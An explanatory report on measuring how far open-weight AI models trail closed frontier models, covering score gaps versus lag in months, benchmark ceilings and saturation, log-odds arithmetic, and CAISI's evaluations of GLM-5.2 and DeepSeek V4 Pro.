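# Measuring how far open-weight AI models trail the frontier when benchmarks near their ceiling

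## Open-weight models, the frontier, and two ways to state the gap

An open-weight model is an AI model with trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, that anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and customers use it through an app or a paid programming interface. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude models are closed. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones for years. Estimates of the gap from researchers, companies and governments in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about evidence, but a good deal of it comes from people using the same name for different measurements.

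Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The distinction hardly matters for measuring capability, because anyone with the weights can use everything the model can do without knowing how its makers trained it. The makers also cannot take the weights back.

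### Benchmarks and their ceilings

Testers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. The frontier is the most capable model released by a given date. The closed frontier is the best closed model so far, and the open frontier is the best open-weight model so far.

Every benchmark has a ceiling, the highest score it allows in practice. The ceiling is often below 100% because some answers in the key are wrong, so a model that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong. Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the ceiling. Once the leading models score close to the ceiling, the benchmark is saturated and barely separates them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, lists saturation among the ongoing problems of AI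 measurement and notes that tests meant to stay hard for years now become saturated within months.

For example, in April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, gave four models three mathematics contests, and every model scored between 90% and 100% on each. On one contest, GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, both scored 96% (CAISI, 2026). The two models scored far apart on CAISI's harder tests, though they would look equal to anyone who saw only that contest.

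Saturation is also why no single benchmark covers the whole history of the gap. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which someone builds a test to tell current models apart, developers train toward it until it saturates, and the field moves on to another. Grade-school word problems gave way to the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and then to tests of whether a model can work unaided in a software terminal.

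### Points and months

There are two ways to state how far one group of models trails another. The score gap is the difference in percentage points between two models' scores on one benchmark, which is a vertical distance on a chart of scores against time. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it, which is a horizontal distance on the same chart.

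Suppose that a benchmark produces these best scores over one invented year:

| Date | New release | Closed frontier | Open frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Closed model A | 40% | 25% |
| 1 May | Closed model B | 60% | 25% |
| 1 July | Open-weight model P | 60% | 40% |
| 1 September | Closed model C | 70% | 40% |
| 1 November | Open-weight model Q | 70% | 60% |

Each frontier stays flat until a better model comes out, then jumps. The score gap is 20 points in July, 30 in September and 10 in November. Someone looking only at these gaps could conclude in September that open-weight models were falling behind and in November that they had nearly caught up. But the lag stays at six months, since model P reaches 40% six months after model A, and model Q reaches 60% six months after model B.

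The score gap shrinks in November because the closed frontier has slowed down. It gained 20 points between January and May but only 10 between May and September. Near a benchmark's ceiling, this slowdown becomes the main reason the gap narrows. If the closed frontier rises from 96% to 98% over six months, an open-weight model exactly six months behind will trail by two points, which will look like a tie on a leaderboard.

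One complication with lag is that it depends on the day it is measured. In the example, the open frontier stays at 40% from July to the end of October, while the time since model A first reached that score grows from six months to ten. Raschka (2026) shows the same effect for a real model in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, with the same score on the same index. Both numbers are right, so an estimate of lag needs to include its measurement date.

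Some levels also have no open-weight match yet. In the example, no open-weight model has reached 70% by 1 November, so the lag at that level is known only to exceed two months. The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates the backward-looking question (how long ago was the frontier where the follower is now?) from the forward-looking one (how long until the follower reaches today's frontier?). Published lags nearly always answer the backward-looking question. Someone preparing for the spread of the newest capability needs an answer to the forward-looking one, which is a forecast.

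With real models, the gap can look large in points but small in months. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used average of several benchmarks. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points higher. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that a closed model had reached GLM-5.2's level only 3.4 months earlier.

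### Three figures from spring 2026

Three estimates from the spring of 2026 look hard to reconcile. Stanford HAI put the gap between American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lag by four months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

The 2.7% is a difference in ratings, not a score gap or a lag. The ratings come from Arena, a website where visitors see two models' answers to a request and vote for the better one. Arena turns these votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464.

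A percentage of a rating means very little, because the rating scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every model's rating would leave every predicted result unchanged but shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%. The 39-point difference is informative, since by the usual chess formula it implies that voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 match-ups. Stanford HAI's AI Index gives the 49-point gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model as 3.4% in one place and 3.3% in another. These figures match division by the lower and the higher rating, respectively.

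Votes are also an indirect measure of capability. If a visitor asks for something that both models do well, the vote depends on style. Stanford HAI cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who argue that developers can test variants privately on Arena and that training on Arena-style data improves results there. A high rating may therefore partly reflect tuning for Arena.

The remaining difference is between two estimates in months, Epoch AI's four and CAISI's eight. Epoch AI averaged over the best open-weight models of January to May, using its own index of many benchmarks, while CAISI tested one model on a suite that included non-public tests. The choice of test can change the lag by four months even when the closed model is the same. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 at 4.3 months, using a single score threshold. Cloutier and colleagues,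 using a composite of several benchmarks, counted 8.5 months before a revised version of R1 closed the gap that o1 had opened.

### Which models against which

The 2.7% figure compares countries, while the four-month figure compares open-weight with closed models. Writers often treat these as the same gap. In July 2026 Interconnects, a newsletter by the researcher Nathan Lambert, reported that "either the open-to-closed or American-to-Chinese" gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months. This is understandable because nearly all the leading open-weight models of 2026 came from China. A few years earlier, they almost always came from Meta, an American company (Lambert, 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*).

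The two comparisons still give different results. On Arena in March 2026, the best Chinese model scored ten points higher than the best open-weight model, GLM-5, so the best Chinese model was closed. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to fourteen. Meta led open-weight developers for much of that time, which probably explains part of the difference. By December 2026, Chinese developers had taken the open-weight lead. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

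CAISI's eight-month figure falls between the two comparisons because DeepSeek V4 Pro is both open-weight and Chinese. CAISI's chart compares the best released American models with the best released Chinese ones, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Quoting the eight months as an open-closed lag assumes that no American open-weight model and no closed Chinese model would change the result.

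Another comparison is between released and unreleased models, since developers finish models well before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay between the end of training and release at 218 days for GPT-4. For Claude Fable 5 they allow 114 days, assuming that Mythos, the related model that Anthropic held back from general release, finished training in mid-February 2026. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, selected outside organizations got it on 7 April, and Fable 5, which scaling01 rates as almost equally capable, went on general release on 9 June. Measuring the lag from 24 February instead of 9 June makes it 105 days longer for practically the same level of capability.

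The frontier as defined above includes only released models. Most published lags follow the same rule because release dates are public, so they measure how long the public waits for a downloadable equivalent and probably understate how far ahead the leading laboratories are. Dating the open-weight model also takes care, because a developer may announce a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July. Until the weights are out, customers can use such a model only as they would a closed one.

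### Why the lag matters, and how to measure it

People who defend computer systems treat the lag as warning time. A closed developer can refuse dangerous requests and cut off an abuser, but nobody can do either once a model runs on someone else's machine. Interconnects calls the delay a natural buffer and adds that three, six or nine months are all short. Such figures can age quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that Moonshot released a rival model ten weeks later. For developers, the lag is the period in which a closed model has no cheap substitute. Cloutier and colleagues report that investors fear a short lag would turn models into a commodity and ruin the leading laboratories' margins.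 Governments use the estimate when they consider restrictions. According to Interconnects, the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its trade blacklist in 2025, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A four-month error in the estimate could change the case for either measure.

To produce a lag that can bear such uses, an analyst works through these steps in order:

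1. Fix the comparison. Name the two groups of models, the area of capability, and the event that dates each model, such as general sale or publication of the weights.
2. Check every candidate benchmark for a ceiling, and set aside those that no longer separate the leading models.
3. Run the models on tests with headroom, including held-out tests, whose questions nobody has published, so that no model can have trained on them. Give each model equally good elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and budgets that draw out its best performance.
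4. Where no harder test exists, correct the scores for the ceiling, since a point gained at 95% takes more capability than a point gained at 60%.
5. Combine the results on one capability scale. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, does this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together.
6. Link old benchmarks to new ones through models that took both, so that the scale reaches back past the tests now in use.
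7. Read the lag off the scale in months, with a range of uncertainty, and count the levels that no open-weight model has reached as waits still running.
8. Repeat the work for the particular capability that a decision depends on, because a model can be three months behind at coding and much further behind at breaking into computers.

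## How a ceiling shrinks the score gap, and how to detect it

A benchmark score rises with capability along an S-shaped curve. A modest improvement adds little to the score of a weak model that fails almost every question. The same improvement adds a lot in the middle of the curve, where many questions are just becoming solvable, and very little at the top, where only a few hard questions are left. Two models a fixed distance apart in capability can therefore have very different scores on one test and nearly equal scores on another.

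### The logistic curve and log-odds

The standard formula for this shape is the logistic curve. Epoch AI uses it in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on dozens of benchmarks into a position on one scale:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability and e is the constant 2.718. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The benchmark's slope, a, sets how sharply the score rises around that point. When the slope is steep, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most questions to passing most of them, so the benchmark saturates quickly.

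The quantity a × (C − D) is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At a score of 50% the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0, and at 90% the odds are 9 and the log-odds are 2.2. On the logistic curve, log-odds rise linearly with capability, so on any one test a given lead in capability produces the same lead in log-odds, however high or low the two models score.

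A lead of one log-odds unit multiplies the odds by 2.718. If the weaker model scores 90%, its odds are 9 and the stronger model's are about 24.5. That means 24.5 successes for every failure, or a score of 96%. The same arithmetic from other starting points gives:

| Weaker model's score | Its log-odds | Score of a model one unit ahead | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 73% | 23 points |
| 90% | 2.2 | 96% | 6 points |
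| 97% | 3.5 | 98.9% | 1.9 points |

The stronger model's lead is the same in every row, but on a leaderboard it would look large in the top row and negligible in the bottom one. Near the ceiling, error rates show the difference more clearly than scores do. In the bottom row, the weaker model gets 3% of the questions wrong and the stronger gets 1.1% wrong, which is less than half as many mistakes.

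Real models' scores flatten in the same way. On OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a high-school mathematics competition, DeepSeek-V3 scored 16% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 53%. Epoch AI places them about five and a half ECI points apart. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, at their high reasoning settings, are also about five and a half points apart, but they scored 87% and 91%. The index is partly based on these scores, so the example illustrates the curve but does not prove it.

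Using log-odds as the unit is a convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects to treating a 50%, then 73%, then 88% chance of outscoring a rival as equal steps of ability. Those percentages are one log-odds unit apart, so the objection applies here too. It has a limited effect on a lag, which depends on when a closed model first reached a given level, because stretching or squeezing the scale does not change the order in which models passed that level. It is a bigger problem for a claim that the capability gap has halved.

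### Why a score near the ceiling says so little

A question is informative when the tester cannot predict the result. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calculates the information one question gives about a model as the square of the question's slope times p(1−p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. p(1−p) peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%, then falls to 0.09 at 90%, 0.029 at 97% and 0.0099 at 99%. To match the precision of 100 questions at the 50% level, a tester needs about 280 questions at 90%, 860 at 97% and 2,500 at 99%.

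The information a test question provides depends on the model taking it. A test that no longer separates the leading models may still separate smaller or older ones, so an analyst can keep it for the early part of a lag series after dropping it for the latest models.

Near the ceiling, a model's score has a smaller error bar, but the score measures capability less precisely. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. On a 100-question test, it is about 5 points for a model at 50% and 1.7 points for a model at 97%. The curve rises 25 points per log-odds unit at 50% but only 2.9 at 97%. Dividing each standard error by the corresponding rate gives the error in capability, which is 0.2 log-odds units for the model at 50% and 0.6 for the model at 97%.

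In May 2026, Ihle and Bynke's *A benchmark is a sensor* made this conversion for real benchmarks. It divided the scatter of actual scores around each benchmark's ECI curve by the steepness of the curve. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, a score of 50% corresponds to 161.6 ECI points, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% corresponds to 176, give or take 4. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150. The error range at 95% is therefore 8 points wide, two fifths of the distance between models released almost fourteen months apart.

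The exact error at 95% is doubtful because Ihle and Bynke assumed that scores scatter equally at every height on the curve, though they acknowledge that real scores tend to scatter less near its ends. If the scatter shrank as fast as sampling error does, the error at 95% would be about 1.7 points instead of 4, which is still more than twice the error at 50%. The curve will also have moved, because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed another 7 in June, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

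A score of 95% on Tier 4 was hypothetical in May. By September, OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, had reported a score of 97.6% for the model on the corrected version, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. If the old curve still holds for the corrected test, the method that gave 4 points at 95% would give about 8 points at 97.6%.

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) supports the same conclusion, though less firmly than its headline numbers suggest. It analyzed 12 models question by question, using 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks. At the capability of the strongest model, 88% of the questions carried almost no information. That figure treats the estimated difficulty of every question as exact, and allowing for uncertainty in those estimates cuts it to 6.5%. The paper also found that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models were clearly separated. That result is doubtful,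 because the ordinary standard error of a score on nearly 30,000 questions is about 0.3 points. Much of the uncertainty probably comes from the statistical approximation. Several of the models also date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about the current frontier.

### One model, nine tests

CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, examined GLM-5.2 in July 2026, after Z.ai released it on 16 June. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December 2025. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found a shorter lag of 3.4 months for the same model. CAISI estimated overall capability with an item response model fitted to 35 models and 15 benchmarks. It also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with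 those of Claude Opus 4.6, which is slightly newer than GPT-5.2.

The assessment also gives separate scores on nine current benchmarks. The table below compares GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Attack known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 | 1.6 |
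| CTF Archive Diamond | Solve security puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 26.3 | 1.1 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a tool in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 | 1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
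| OTIS AIME 2025 | High-school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | High-school competition mathematics | 95.5 | 97.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| SMT 2025 | High-school competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.0 | −2.8 | −0.9 |

GLM-5.2 averages 97.3 on the three mathematics tests and Mythos Preview averages 97.4, so an analyst with only those tests would report a tie. The two models are 36 points apart on ExploitBench and 38 points apart on PortBench.

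The two gap columns show that the same log-odds gap produces a smaller score gap near the ceiling. The models are about one log-odds unit apart on CTF Archive, SWE-Bench Verified and OTIS AIME. That difference is 26 points on CTF Archive, where the scores lie on either side of 50%, but 14 points on SWE-Bench Verified and less than one point on OTIS AIME. The OTIS AIME gap is well within the test's error, so it should not count as a measurement. A gap of under one point at the ceiling is compatible with both a large difference in capability and no difference.

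GLM-5.2 averages 70.6 across all nine tests and Mythos Preview averages 84.5, a gap of 13.9 points. That number describes none of the tests well, because the gap averages 24.7 points on the five tests where no model passed 90% and half a point on the other four. The overall gap also depends on how many old tests the tester includes, even if the models stay the same. It would be 20.8 points without the three mathematics contests, and 10.4 with three more contests on which the models tied.

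The mathematics scores show only that both models can solve high-school competition problems. The models score near the maximum on every mathematics test in the assessment, so the results can't show whether they are equally good at harder mathematics. The prompt also affected scores on these contests more than the choice of model did. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai and reports that scores were 5–10% lower without it, while the average scores of the best and worst of the five models differed by only two points.

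### Five checks for a ceiling

A quick screen is to ignore very low and very high scores. Epoch AI computes a model's index for a single field, such as mathematics, only if the model has scored between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. The checks below are more exact, and the early ones need only published scores.

The value of one question, in percentage points, is 100 divided by the number of questions. One question is worth 3.3 points on a 30-question test such as OTIS AIME, and 1.8 and 1.7 points on the other two mathematics tests, which have 55 and 58 questions. A gap smaller than one question can only come from averaging several passes through the test. GLM-5.2's 98.6% and Mythos Preview's 99.5% on OTIS AIME fit seven passes, with 207 and 209 correct answers out of 210, which would make the gap two answers. Headroom can also be counted in questions. GPT-6 Astra has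 one problem left on Tier 4, so no later model can beat it there by more than one problem.

When a test score is the share of questions answered correctly, its standard error is the square root of p(1−p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For a model at 97% on a 30-question test, that is 3.1 points. The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 4.4 points when both are near 97%. By the usual rule, a gap has to be about twice its standard error before a tester can rule out chance, or nearly nine points here. Only three points of room remain above 97%, so even a perfect score from a better model would not be enough to rule out chance.

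Running the same test many times does little to reduce the uncertainty in a model's score. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Most of the uncertainty came from which problems the test contained, and repetition cannot reduce that. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the error bar by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the model with the most variable answers. The models ran at a setting that keeps their answers fairly predictable, so repetition might help more at other settings.

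Zhou and colleagues found that counting every attempt as an independent question gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as they should be for performance on exactly the same problems. The published error of 0.8 points for GLM-5.2 on OTIS AIME matches the formula with all 210 attempts counted separately. Because a lag estimate is about general capability, the relevant interval is the one for new problems, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than 0.8 points.

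Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Position* that the usual error bars are generally far too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. At a perfect score, the formula for them fails completely because it gives an error of zero. CAISI, for example, reports GPT-5.5's score on OTIS AIME as 100.0 ± 0.0, but a model with a true success rate of 90.5% on such questions would still get 30 out of 30 about one time in twenty.

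*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into an index of saturation. The index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores on a benchmark, divided by the gap's standard error. It is near 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and near 0 when it could not. Of the 60 benchmarks the paper examined, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which it classes as high or very high saturation.

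The index detects only that the best models' scores are bunched together, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. An analyst has to check separately how high the scores are. If they are far below the actual ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again.

The index is also sensitive to an assumption about test size. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root so that huge benchmarks don't dominate. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and the top five models in OpenAI's September comparison scored between 93.7% and 96.0% on it. Its index is 0.93 with the square root, which counts as very high saturation, but 0.34 with the actual number of questions, which counts as moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same switch across all their benchmarks, the ranking barely changed,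 but only 18% of the benchmarks kept their category. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks by how saturated they seem than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

**The share of questions that every leading model solves.** A question that all the leading models answer correctly adds the same amount to each score, so it doesn't help rank them. Neither does a question that they all fail, which may also have a wrong answer key. If the leading models all solve 180 questions on a 200-question test and all fail another 8, only the remaining 12 affect their ranking, and the test separates them no better than a 12-question test would.

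This check ideally uses each model's result on each question, but total scores alone still set a limit. The share of questions that at least one model misses cannot exceed the sum of the models' miss rates. On OTIS AIME, the five models in CAISI's assessment missed 1.4%, 0.5%, 2.9%, 0% and 2.9%, which adds up to 7.7%. On an average pass, then, all five models solved the same 92% or more of the questions, nearly 28 of the 30, and the whole ranking depended on the other two or so.

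**Rank reversals between runs.** Rerunning the test shows whether the models finish in the same order. Comparing individual answers also helps, since they can change between runs even when the total score doesn't. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the original 48 problems, one through the ChatGPT website and one on Epoch's own testing setup. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but only four were the same in both.

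If a second run costs too much, an analyst can simulate one by resampling. For a test with 99 problems, the analyst draws 99 at random with repeats allowed, rescores every model on that draw, and repeats this thousands of times. If two models swap places in more than about 5% of the draws, their order is unresolved. Zhou and colleagues did this and resampled the runs as well. Among the 16 models they ranked, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs were unresolved. GPT-4.1 beat the smaller GPT-4.1 mini in only 57% of the draws. All but one of the models had plausible ranks spanning two to four places.

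Similar tests can stand in for repeated runs. The three mathematics contests in the GLM-5.2 assessment are similar, but the five models rank differently on each. Mythos Preview comes first on PUMaC and last on SMT, while GLM-5.2 comes last on PUMaC and second on SMT. Differences in mathematical skill can't plausibly explain both orders, but chance easily can when every model scores at least 95%.

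**Agreement with tests that have headroom.** According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, scores on different benchmarks are normally highly correlated. If a test near its ceiling ranks models differently from tests with headroom, its order is most likely noise. GLM-5.2 beats Claude Opus 4.8 on the average of the three mathematics tests, 97.3 to 96.7, and by half a point on GPQA Diamond. Opus 4.8 leads by 5 to 19 points on each of the five tests where no model passed 90%.

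The comparison is cleanest within one subject, since models differ in their strengths. In OpenAI's September comparison, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by ten points on Tier 4 but trails it by eight on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. Both tests had headroom for Fable 5.1, so the opposite results probably reflect a real difference between the models. In the same comparison, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 93.7% on GPQA Diamond, but they scored 87.8% and 73.2% on Tier 4. The tie is weak evidence that they are equally good at science, because many unequal pairs of models would tie on a test with so little headroom.

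A benchmark that passes these checks can fail them within a few months. In July 2026 the best score on ExploitBench in the CAISI assessment was 57.2%. By September OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then built a version of the benchmark using software flaws from the previous three months, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%.

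## Choosing and running tests that can show a real gap

ExploitBench had plenty of headroom in July 2026 and none by September, so an analyst has to choose tests knowing that they will soon run out of headroom. Even with headroom, a comparison can hide a real gap or create a false one if a model saw the questions during training, a developer publishes only the tests that favor its model, or a tester runs one model with better software or a larger budget than another.

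### What to ask of a test suite

Tests are most useful when both models score between roughly 20% and 80%. Scores near zero hide the size of a gap just as scores near the ceiling do.

Held-out questions matter because models train on web text that includes published test questions and often their answers. However, outsiders cannot check held-out questions for mistakes, and anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to its developer's servers, which makes them a little less secret each time.

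The analyst should also choose the test suite before seeing any results. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published 35 benchmark scores. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 counted 12 tests of vision, 12 of agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools), 8 of coding and 3 of reasoning and knowledge. The list had no tests of cybersecurity and no serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

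Even on an index compiled by outsiders, the measured gap depends on which tests they pick and how they weight them. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Using that index, scaling01 estimated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier. The same method gave 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index.

A suite that never changes will saturate, however, so Cloutier and colleagues call it a mistake to measure every generation of models with a single set of benchmarks. An analyst can meet both demands by fixing the rule for replacing tests instead of the list of tests. The rule might be to add a harder test in a subject as soon as any model scores above 90% on the current one, and to keep the old test for older models.

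The models should run under equal conditions, with comparable budgets and software and a correctly installed copy of the open-weight model. Otherwise the gap partly reflects how much effort the tester put into each model.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tried to meet all four demands when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and it published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held-out: PortBench, which CAISI built, and an unpublished version of the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes ARC-AGI-2, calls this version "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

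| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
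| Mathematics | OTIS AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Estimated rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI fitted the ratings with a one-parameter item response model, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro's rating of 800 is 460 points below GPT-5.5's, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. The ratio is smaller when calculated from whole-test scores. On CTF-Archive, scores of 71% and 32% give an odds ratio of only about five, because the test mixes tasks that are easy for both models with tasks that are hard for both.

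CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, the model looked level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. In that report, DeepSeek estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier, a larger gap than those scores suggested.

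The table shows where the two-month and eight-month estimates diverge. On the three benchmarks with the most headroom (CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), V4 Pro averages 41%, Opus 4.6 averages 56% and GPT-5.5 averages 76%. On the other six, V4 Pro averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%. An analyst who dropped the three hard tests would rate V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6, which CAISI rates 199 points higher.

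### Objections to the suite

The most obvious objection is that the choice of tests determines the result. CAISI weighted the five domains equally. Among the nine benchmarks, cyber and abstract reasoning have one each, and PortBench is one of two in software. If only these nine counted, those three tests, on which V4 Pro trails furthest, would carry half the weight. A suite with more science and fewer agent tasks would have produced a shorter lag.

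To show a gap, a test needs headroom, meaning room for stronger models to score higher. The six tests on which V4 Pro keeps up do a poor job of separating any models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are 511 rating points apart, which means about 19 times the odds of success, yet their averages on those six tests differ by only seven points. The exact lag in months still depends on how much weight abstract reasoning gets, which the data don't determine.

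A skeptic could also suspect CAISI of bias, since it belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose Secretary declared that "American AI dominates" when CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. CAISI states that it committed to the suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench to check its scores, but ARC-AGI-2 comes from an independent foundation, and V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 17 points there, close to the 16-point gap on PortBench. The pattern also predates V4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which covers the September evaluation, reports that the gap across 19 benchmarks was widest in software engineering and cyber.

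The cyber result is the weakest part of the evaluation. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive tasks and used its item response model to estimate the 32% score from those, so one fifth of the weight depends on a partial run. The score is plausible, because GPT-5.4 mini also got 32% and the two models have similar scores elsewhere, but a full run would have been better evidence.

CAISI's check on its own installation also gives limited reassurance. To rule out errors in running the model, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test that needs no tools and on which the model scores near 90%. A fault that made the model lose track during a long software task might not affect that score. Reproducing a published score on an agent benchmark would have tested the conditions that matter most for the eight-month verdict.

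### Telling contamination from saturation

Contamination means a model has trained on material from the test. The model can then answer some questions from memory, so its score overstates its capability. Contamination and saturation both shrink the score gap, but a saturated test needs a harder replacement, while a contaminated one needs questions the model has not seen, which may be no harder.

An analyst can separate them by running the same models on a public test and a held-out test of similar difficulty:

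| Cause of the small gap | On the public test | On a held-out test of similar difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Both models score near the ceiling | The gap stays small |
| Contamination of the open-weight model | The gap is small at any score level | The gap reopens |

The two tests must be of similar difficulty, and few published pairs are. CAISI's software tests include a public one, SWE-Bench Verified, and a non-public one, PortBench, but PortBench is much harder for models at V4 Pro's level. V4 Pro drops 30 points between them, from 74% to 44%, while GPT-5.5 drops only three. GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model from OpenAI, drops 32 points. The pair therefore gives no sign that V4 Pro gained more from public material, for example by training on SWE-Bench, than a comparable closed model did, though both may have gained from it.

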